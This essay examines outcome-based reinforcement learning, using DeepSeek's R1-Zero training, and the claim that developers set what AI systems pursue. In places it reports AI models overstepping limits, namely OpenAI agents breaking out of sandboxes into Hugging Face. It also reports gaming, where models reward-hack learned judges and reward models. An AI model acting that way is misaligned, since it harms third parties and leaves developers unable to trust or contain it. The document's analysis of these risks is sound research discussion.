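# Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning and the Claim That AI Objectives Are Set by Design

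## The claim that developers set what an AI system pursues

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains AI models by having a program score their attempts at a task only by the final result. Developers use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other work where someone can check the answer. It also bears on an older dispute about AI safety. Some defenders of AI, including advocates of openly released models, argue that humanity is in no danger of losing control of AI systems because the systems pursue only what their developers specify.

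Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek provide a test of that argument. DeepSeek made R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025, by applying outcome-based reinforcement learning directly to a model trained only to predict text. It made R1 through a longer process that added worked examples and further rounds of training. DeepSeek published both models' weights, the numbers that determine their output. During training, R1-Zero began to recheck its work, reason at greater length and mix Chinese with English, though its reward did not require any of this. Whether that counts against the argument depends on what "specify" means, and the people who make the argument do not all use the word in the same way.

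### How the training works, in outline

A language model is first trained on a very large amount of text to do a single task. The OECD explainer *What is AI?* describes this task as "predict the next word". A model that has had only this training, and none on rewards or instructions, is a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with four more questions of the same kind, as in an exam paper.

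In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between two computer scientists, LeCun and Manyika (2026) use games to explain the difficulty. A player has to finish the game before knowing whether a sequence of moves was good, so the algorithm must work back from the result to assign credit or blame to individual moves. The same problem arises in mathematics, where a correct final answer does not show which steps contributed to it. Training can strengthen any habit that tends to accompany correct answers, whether or not a developer ever thought of it.

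The score can come from people, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where human raters judge the outputs. LeCun points out in the same conversation that if the output is a program or a mathematical proof, one can run it and check it. A verifiable reward is a score that a rule computes from a match with a known answer or a passed software test, and the program that applies the rule is a verifier. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards its answer. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model and train it further.

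### Three things that "objective" can mean

Suppose a couple want their dog to stay off the sofa. They are out all day and cannot watch it, so they give it a treat whenever they come home and find it on the floor. After a month the dog is on the floor every evening.

The intended objective is the result the couple want, a dog that stays off the sofa. The training objective is the result their rule rewards, a dog that is on the floor when the door opens. The pursued objective is the result that best explains the dog's choices across situations, including new ones. A month of good evenings does not show what the dog is pursuing, because it would earn the same treats whether it had given up the sofa or slept there until it heard the key in the lock. The couple could find out only by changing the situation, for instance by leaving a camera in the room.

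The training objective is the quantity that developers write the training algorithm to increase. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek wrote R1-Zero's. The intended objective was broader, roughly a model that reasons well. The pursued objective has to be inferred from the model's behaviour, and there may be no single result that explains its choices very well. Calling something a pursued objective does not imply that the model is conscious of it or wants it as a person would.

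### Three versions of the claim

The statement that developers set what an AI system pursues can mean at least the following:

1. Developers write the objective, and the system pursues what they wrote. (The authorship claim.)
2. The system has no aims beyond the ones it received. (The no-further-aims claim.)
3. Developers may get an objective wrong, but they can find the mistake and fix it. (The correction claim.)

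Someone can accept that developers do not write a language model's aims and still think that developers can correct whatever goes wrong.

Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the claim that developers set what an AI system pursues. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he said that engineers could make AI safe by giving it objectives that it has to abide by. They would "hard-wire those objectives so the system, by construction, cannot produce an output" that breaks the guardrails. He added that designing the guardrails was less difficult than people had claimed, since it resembled designing laws for people. That comparison is less reassuring than he seems to intend, because people often find loopholes in laws and legislatures have to keep amending them.

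LeCun made a milder version of this claim to Manyika in 2026. Even if AI systems become better than people at research, he said, "We will still tell them what to work on". He compared this to the relationship between a doctoral supervisor and a student. But choosing a student's topic determines little about how the student works on it, and LeCun himself said that students "redirect things a bit".

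In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, plainly states the claim that AI has no aims beyond those its developers set: "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He argues that AI is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the idea of an AI deciding to kill humanity "a profound category error", because evolution has not primed AI for a struggle to survive (quoted in AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023).

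Read literally, the claim that AI has no goals contradicts the claim that developers set its goals. The charitable reading is that AI has no goals of its own, and LeCun says something close to that. He told TIME that the desire to dominate belongs to species that evolved to live in hierarchical groups, and that orangutans, which did not, are clever but do not want to dominate anyone. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) traces the behaviour of animals and humans to objectives, or drives. The machines he hopes to build would have objectives too, but engineers would choose them.

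Resting the no-further-aims claim on evolution has two problems. First, whether a system is alive does not seem to matter for predicting its behavior. A chess program is not alive, but the best way to anticipate its moves is still to assume that it is playing to win. Second, a base model learns from text that evolved creatures wrote, so what it imitates includes human aims and habits, though imitating people who want things may fall well short of wanting them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, treats the absence of goals as a property of particular designs. In his interview with Wiblin, he says that it is possible to build pure predictors without hidden or implicit goals, but that the world is demanding and building agents that do have goals.

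LeCun again offers the fullest defence of the correction claim. In the TIME interview he compared AI with airliners, arguing that nobody builds a jet and puts a thousand people in it without testing it first, and that decades of careful engineering made flying safe. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. In October 2026 he extended the argument to current language models. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he told an audience in Seoul that developers can fine-tune large language models (train them a little further) so that they do not give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building a jet.

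LeCun had spoken earlier that month about a real failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have contained the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said.

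The remark supports the authorship claim only if "asked" is read narrowly. Engineers build a sandbox to contain behavior they do not want outside it. If OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and the agents were still doing exactly what it had asked, then what OpenAI asked for differed from what it wanted. The couple with the dog could likewise say that it is doing exactly what they reward it for.

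These October remarks were about OpenAI's own agents and, in Seoul, language models in general, not open weights in particular. LeCun is a prominent advocate of openness, but when TIME asked him about Meta's decision to give its models away, he replied that open models had been around for several years without the mass disinformation or cyberattacks that critics predicted. That argument concerns how people misuse a model, and doesn't address what the model itself pursues or who would correct it once others have copies.

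### A guarantee for machines that nobody has built

LeCun's phrase "by construction" describes a machine built around a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the state that would follow. As he explains to Manyika, a user specifies a target state, and an optimisation procedure searches for a sequence of actions that would lead there. Guardrails would be further conditions on the search. The machine therefore uses the written objective to produce every output, and an engineer who rewrites that objective changes what the machine does next.

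In a language model trained with reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward operates during training, when the algorithm uses the scores to adjust the parameters. The developer then ships those parameters. When someone later asks the model a question, it generates its reply piece by piece, and this process need not involve the verifier or the rule that the developers wrote. Any influence the reward still has comes through its earlier effect on the parameters. LeCun stresses this contrast, saying of language models that "there's no search in a search space". He grants that some systems generate many candidate answers and have a separate network choose among them, but he regards this as a very primitive form of search.

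So LeCun's guarantee does not extend to R1-Zero, and he has never claimed that it does. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and not by fine-tuning, "which is the case for LLMs". In April 2026, he complained that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, and said that this "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He told TIME that "we haven't even begun to solve" the engineering problem of building a safe alternative, because we lack a good design for a superintelligent system.

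For language models, then, he relies on the correction claim and on the method he had contrasted with safety by design. This may be consistent, since he also said in Seoul that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and an imperfect method may be good enough for a weak system. But something he said to Manyika gives a reason to doubt the method. He said that developers fine-tune a model for the common questions, and that there is always a long tail of other questions the training never covered, where the model suddenly produces nonsense. He was talking about knowledge, but it is hard to see why training against dangerous answers would avoid the same problem.

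### What the legal definitions assume

American law still defines AI in terms that fit the claim that developers set its objectives. Section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD's definition used the same phrase until November 2023, when member countries approved a revision that drops "human-defined" and refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" (OECD, 2024).

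According to an OECD note, the edits reflect a scientific consensus that objectives may be explicit, where a developer programs them directly, or implicit, for example "when the system is capable of learning new objectives". The OECD cites ChatGPT as one example, saying that nobody explicitly programmed its objectives and that it acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly through RLHF.

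The OECD's *What is AI?* goes into more detail, and the detail matters for R1-Zero. It sorts objectives into four overlapping groups:

- explicit and human-defined, where the developer encodes the objective directly
- implicit in rules, as when a driving system stops at red lights and nothing in it mentions avoiding accidents
- implicit in training data, where the system picks up objectives from its examples and the engineer may be unaware of them
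- only partly known at the outset, as when a recommender system gradually learns what a user likes

The classification lists reinforcement learning systems as examples in the explicit group and language models that imitate human writing in the group for training data. R1-Zero belongs in both, since DeepSeek took a model that had learned by imitation and trained it against a written rule. A defender of the authorship claim could reasonably cite the explicit group. But the objective function that the developer encodes there is the training objective. The classification does not cover what a system will pursue in situations that its training never included.

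The OECD also says that an AI system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human", even when they are implicit, and adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives. Both statements can be true, because an objective can be traced to the person who started the process even if that person did not choose the result or know about it. The person can still be responsible for that result.

None of this is evidence about any particular model. Congress wrote its definition to set what a law covers. The OECD's change matters slightly more because it came with a technical reason, which was that the old phrase no longer fit the best-known AI systems in use.

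### Grown, not crafted

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote that OECD note, and he had argued long before it that the claim should not reassure us. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he supposes that the claim is true and finds the result alarming. A machine that pursues exactly the objective it was given will do so even when the objective omits something its developers care about, much as King Midas got exactly the touch he asked for. On this argument, developers are wrong to boast that a system faithfully pursues its written objective, because that is the danger.

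Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deny that developers write an AI system's objective. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that companies grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the parameters and can inspect every parameter, but they do not know how the parameters produce the system's behaviour. An engineer who wants to change an aim has no line of code to edit and can only train the system further.

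There is little disagreement about this. LeCun describes the same process when he tells Manyika that the system adjusts its parameters to raise the score of good outputs. The authorship claim is therefore false as a literal description of a language model. The other two claims could still be true, because something that nobody wrote line by line can still turn out as intended, just as farmers who plant wheat get wheat.

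Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need the claim that training towards a target tends to produce a system that pursues something else. Their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it produced people who like sweetness and now make sweeteners with no food value. The obvious objection is that developers, unlike natural selection, test their models and retrain them when they dislike the results. The strength of this objection, the correction claim, depends on whether tests can distinguish between two models that earn the same reward in training but would behave differently outside it.

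## What DeepSeek specified when it trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek has published enough about R1-Zero for an outsider to list most of what its engineers decided, which makes the authorship claim easier to judge. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the algorithm, the reward and the prompt. A revised version adds the training settings and reports a higher final score. Later in 2025, Nature published another version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a long supplement that describes the training questions.

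### Sixteen attempts at one question

A training step starts with a question that has a known answer, such as a math competition problem. A program inserts the question into a fixed prompt template that introduces a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the template, the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer, with the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. A base model would naturally continue that text with an assistant's reasoning.

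The model writes 16 responses to the same question. It produces each response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and because it picks tokens partly at random, the responses differ. Some may go wrong in the first line, and others may reach the same answer in different ways.

A verifier then scores each response. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the tags. DeepSeek adds the two rewards with equal weight. If the format reward is also 1 or 0, a response that is both correct and well formatted scores 2, and a response that is only one of these scores 1.

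Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning. A response with two errors that cancel out scores 2, and so does a lucky guess. Guessing can work on some of the data, since the Nature supplement lists 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. A model that picked at random among four options would be right about a quarter of the time. The developers of another Chinese reasoning model took more care to prevent guessing. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that they removed true-or-false questions from their mathematics data because a model can guess the answers, and that they rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones.

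### Comparing the attempts

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO judges each response against the other responses to the same question. If response i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 16 rewards are spread. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

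Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and that all 16 have their tags in place. The correct responses score 2 and the wrong ones score 1, so the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong response gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (These figures assume a standard deviation that divides by 16. Dividing by 15, another common convention, gives +1.68 and −0.56. DeepSeek does not say which it used.)

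The format reward makes no difference here because every response earned it. Without it, the rewards would be 1 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. It matters only when responses differ in format. If one of the 12 wrong responses had also left out its tags, it would have scored 0 and received an advantage of about −2.25, while the other 11 wrong responses would have received only −0.36. So the format reward probably had most of its effect early in training, and little once the model used the tags reliably.

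The advantages also depend on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that responses are compared within one question because a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic. But if all 16 responses are wrong, or all 16 are right, the comparison can't distinguish them, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a failure of GRPO on hard questions, where the model most needs guidance. Some later developers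 discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong response. Either way, the model learns to solve only problems that it can already solve some of the time.

DeepSeek chose GRPO over an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), mainly to save computing power. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict from a partial response how much reward the finished response will earn. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward. The Nature supplement adds that the prediction is especially difficult for long chains of thought, since a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on mathematics problems using a smaller model, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful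 tuning. So there is no reason to think only GRPO could have produced R1-Zero's scores.

### Which parts of a response get the credit

In the example above, each of the four correct responses has an advantage of +1.73, and GRPO applies that number to every token in the response. If a correct response spends three paragraphs on a method that fails, abandons it, and then solves the problem in four lines, the update reinforces the three paragraphs as well as the four lines. If a response is sound until a slip in the last line makes its answer wrong, the update discourages all of the sound steps too. *InT* (2026) describes both effects and tries to correct them by identifying which steps caused a failure.

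Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the problem "sucking supervision through a straw" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, because the model does a lot of work but gets back only a single number, which the algorithm applies to everything the model wrote. He thinks a person would instead review the solution and ask which parts had gone well.

This criticism is fair for a single response, but over many responses much of the noise should cancel. Take some habit that has no connection with getting the answer right, such as restating the question before starting. Say it appears in 2 of the 4 correct responses and 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The upward pushes total 2 × 1.73 and the downward pushes total 6 × 0.58, and these are equal. Now say that it appears in 3 of the 4 correct responses and still in 6 of the 12 wrong ones. The balance is then about +1.73 and the habit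 grows. (This is simplified, since the effect of each push also depends on how likely the model already was to write those words.)

DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 responses each in every training step, which is 512 responses per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. With that many responses to average over, a habit only weakly correlated with correct answers can become more common, whether or not it helps. For instance, a model might restate the question mostly when the problem is easy enough to restate, and GRPO's comparison of responses to the same question would remove only part of that kind of correlation.

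### Two limits on each update

The advantage is only part of what the algorithm increases. For each response, GRPO's full objective contains

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

and the algorithm averages this over the 16 responses and over the questions. Here ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to response i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote that response. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of itself. The engineers choose the numbers ε and β. This formula, with the reward rule that feeds into it, is R1-Zero's training objective in the strict sense.

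The clip term limits how much the algorithm can gain from any one response. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives 0.2 as an example value of ε. At that value, the algorithm gains nothing more once a correct response is 1.2 times as likely as before. The limit matters because an algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and by the later updates the model differs from the one that wrote them. DeepSeek reports its value of ε only for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, R1-Zero's successor. That value was 10, which is very loose because a response could become 11 times as likely before the limit applied.

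When MiniMax's engineers applied GRPO directly to a base model, long chains of thought did not develop as they had hoped, and controlled experiments led them to blame clipping. Words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" were rare in the base model's output. A rare word can easily become several times more likely in one update, and once it had passed the clipping limit, it was excluded from the updates that followed. MiniMax reports that the problem was especially pronounced in its own unusual model design, and it was making 16 rounds of updates from each batch, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. The engineers had chosen a setting that is used to keep training stable, and they had to run experiments to find out that it was also affecting whether the model learned to recheck its work.

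The other limit is the penalty for drift, βD, where D is x − log x − 1 and x is the reference model's probability for a response divided by the current model's. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero, against 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. So for most of the run, the penalty held the model near a recent copy of itself, and that copy could move far from the base model. The Nature supplement describes this as a compromise between stable training and room to explore.

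Other developers have made different choices. MiniMax dropped the penalty, and so did *Reasoning Curriculum*, which also dropped the format reward on the grounds that it can hinder exploration. But when *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested GRPO without the penalty on models trained from scratch, with a reward only at the end, the error rate rose during training. Those models had no earlier training on text, which may explain the difference. The penalty is a design decision with no single right answer, and DeepSeek chose a weak penalty.

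### Why a rule did the scoring

Developers often use a learned reward model, a second AI model trained to predict how good a response is. DeepSeek decided against one for R1-Zero. It had found that a reward model may lead to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained earns high rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. Retraining the reward model as R1-Zero changed would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

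DeepSeek had similar trouble with models that score each step of the reasoning, which would seem to solve the credit problem because they can tell useful steps from useless ones. DeepSeek gives three reasons they did not work well enough: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a learned judge of steps again leads to reward hacking. Karpathy made the same point about reward hacking to Patel when discussing language models as judges. He said training against one might work for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000, far fewer than the 10,400 in R1-Zero's training, because the model being trained will find flaws in the judge to exploit.

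A rule that compares two numbers offers much less to exploit, but it limits the reward to what a rule can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. In a proof, the steps matter as much as the conclusion. If the intended objective was a model that reasons well, DeepSeek gave up some of the most direct evidence of good reasoning to get a reward it could trust. I think that was probably a sensible choice for a first experiment, but it widened the gap between what DeepSeek wanted and what it rewarded.

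### What people chose and what they left open

The decisions that people made about R1-Zero include at least these:

- the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with everything it had already learned from its training text
- the questions, which the Nature supplement puts at about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, all in Chinese or English
- the answer keys and the software tests
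- the reward rule, with accuracy and format weighted equally
- the prompt template, which tells the model to think before it answers
- GRPO and its settings, including 16 responses per question and a new reference model every 400 steps
- a cap on the length of a response, which DeepSeek raised during the run
- the number of training steps, 10,400

This long list supports the view that AI systems are products of design. DeepSeek chose the training problems and decided when to stop training. The idea of reasoning before answering also came from DeepSeek, which put that instruction in the template.

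The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned between the tags. A model earned the same reward whether it solved an equation by algebra or by trying numbers until one worked, and whether or not it checked its answer. A correct response of 200 tokens scored the same as a correct response of 20,000, provided that both fitted under the cap. The verifier compared only the final answer with the key, so the reasoning could be in English, Chinese or a mixture. It could read like a textbook, a conversation or private notes, and the score would be the same even if no person could follow it.

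DeepSeek left these things open on purpose. It explains in *DeepSeek-R1* that it constrained only the structure of the response, and avoided requiring reflection or promoting particular strategies, so that it could observe how the model developed by itself. The Nature supplement also gives a practical reason, arguing that worked examples written by people are not always the best for a model to learn from, because people often leave out the parts where they check a step.

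What DeepSeek left open could still be influenced by other things. The base model already had tendencies, and settings such as clipping can favour one habit over another, as MiniMax discovered. The lists above separate what DeepSeek stated from what it didn't, but they cannot show where any particular habit came from.

### The result, and what it says about the claim

DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary school students. Before reinforcement learning, the base model answered 15.6% of the questions correctly, averaged over 16 attempts at each. After training, R1-Zero's score was 71.0% in the first version of the paper and 77.9% in the revised version. When DeepSeek took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, the first version's figure rose to 86.7%.

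These scores were remarkable in January 2025 for a model trained with no worked examples. An early version of OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, scored 74.4% on the same test. R1-Zero did less well at programming. In the first version of the paper, it solved 50.0% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, compared with 63.4% for the early o1. Its rating on problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces was 1,444, well below the 1,820 that the smaller o1-mini achieved. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero scored 95.9%, slightly ahead of both OpenAI models.

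The AIME result gives the authorship claim some support. DeepSeek wrote a rule that rewards correct answers, and the trained model produces far more of them, including on a competition exam. The claim that "the system pursues what they wrote" is true of R1-Zero if it means only that training raised what DeepSeek measured.

This is a much weaker statement than LeCun's claim about hard-wired objectives. DeepSeek said that it gave the model incentives rather than teaching it how to solve problems, and that the model developed its own strategies. The developers specified a test of success, and training searched over millions of attempts for ways to pass it. A defender could reply that people often delegate like this, as when a client tells an engineer how much weight a bridge must carry and leaves the design to her. But the client can ask to see the drawings before anyone builds the bridge, and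 other engineers can check them. During R1-Zero's training, the only check on the model's method was whether its final answer matched the key.

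## What the base model brought and what the reward added

DeepSeek's reward did not specify R1-Zero's methods, and researchers disagree about where those methods came from. Some think outcome rewards create abilities the base model lacked, as trial and error has done for programs that play Go. Others think the rewards only select among things the base model could already do, making the successful ones more common. The answer affects who or what sets a model's tendencies. If the reward only selects, the tendencies were already in the base model, which got them from text.

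*DeepSeek-R1* hypothesizes in its introduction that unrestricted reinforcement learning encourages "novel reasoning capabilities", but its conclusion says the results show that models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

### What went into DeepSeek-V3-Base

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek reports that the text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books. A substantial part of it was mathematics and code, so DeepSeek infers that the model had seen many reasoning traces, passages in which someone works through a problem. DeepSeek says this exposure let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones.

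Some of the web pages contained what DeepSeek calls a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepts that its base model may have learned from those models indirectly, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pre-training. So although DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples after pre-training, the base model had already been trained on many, including some written by other AI systems.

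Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed the Nature version of the paper, thinks this starting point was essential. He explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek needed a decent guesser to begin with, since GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce when every attempt fails. Training then makes a correct answer that was already among the model's likelier guesses its likeliest one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They tested DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems and concluded from its success within eight attempts that it was ready for reinforcement learning, as were the other base models they tried.

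This argument is right about any single update, but it does not rule out training creating new abilities over many updates. Suppose training makes a model reliable on problems it used to solve one time in ten. The model may then start to solve some harder problems one time in ten, and training can reinforce those solutions next. After enough rounds, the model could solve problems that the base model would never have solved.

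### Counting successes in k attempts

To test whether training creates new abilities or selects among those the base model already has, researchers compare the base and trained models on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Its score on a test is the average pass@k over all the questions.

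On a hypothetical two-question test, the base model solves the first question in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first question in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the base model on an ordinary test, where each question gets one attempt. With 100 attempts at each, though, the base model almost always solves the first question and usually solves the second, so it can solve more questions at least occasionally.

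Training for correct answers can make a model worse at a question it rarely solves. At a 2% success rate, there is a 72% chance that all 16 of GRPO's attempts fail, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier questions change the same parameters and can make the approach that occasionally solved the hard question even rarer.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

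In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, a method called zero-RL. They tested models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

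*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* reports a training run in which the average success rate on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of questions the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. The paper also compares six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and finds that the choice made little difference.

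Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts could guess the right one. To check whether the base models had done this, the researchers read the chains of thought for the hardest questions that the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such questions. On AIME it had one for 5 of 6, leaving aside an ambiguous case. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

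They also claim that the base models were already likely to produce the trained models' reasoning. The evidence for this is thinner, because it comes from only two AIME problems. On those problems, the trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as its own more typical output.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, gave a different result. A Qwen model that had learned from R1's chains of thought did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. So the small models could learn new ways of reasoning, but in these experiments they learned them from worked examples, not from rewards.

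Yue and colleagues did not compare DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero, and they leave open whether more training would let a model permanently overtake its base.

### Evidence that rewards can create abilities

NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) addresses that question with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The researchers periodically reset the reference model, as DeepSeek had. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong, the range of problems it could solve did not grow, or even narrowed as Yue and colleagues describe. The two results may therefore be compatible, since Yue and colleagues worked mostly in areas that the base models already knew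 well. However, NVIDIA started from a model distilled from R1, which is very different from a base model.

Yuan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They taught a language model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, then trained it with outcome rewards on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve these problems, and also solved ones that chained together more functions than it had seen in training. Training it to imitate solutions to the same kind of problem did not have this effect. Because the functions were invented, the model can't have learned these combinations from web text. The problem is a toy one, but the result is good evidence that rewards can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before.

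The dispute was still going in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* appeared. Its title directly contradicts the doubts of Yue and colleagues.

### Rewarding answers at random

If rewards mostly select among existing habits, a very poor reward might sometimes work almost as well as a good one. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training.

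| Which responses earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. But the results depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, also improved when its trainers rewarded wrong answers. Llama models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly either showed no improvement or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

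The researchers traced much of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output, often accurately. Its responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, far more often than those without. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the original model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any further training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points, presumably because that model had no useful habit of this kind.

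It is less obvious how random rewards could favour any habit, because their pushes up and down should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping limit, which is proportional to a token's current probability. With a limit of 1.2 times, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a dependable gain. Clipping may have mattered less for DeepSeek, since the only limit it reports, for one stage of R1's training, is very loose.

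### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest instead, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that training on random rewards may have helped Qwen to recall solutions it had already seen. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. MATH-500 problems and their solutions were therefore probably in Qwen's training text.

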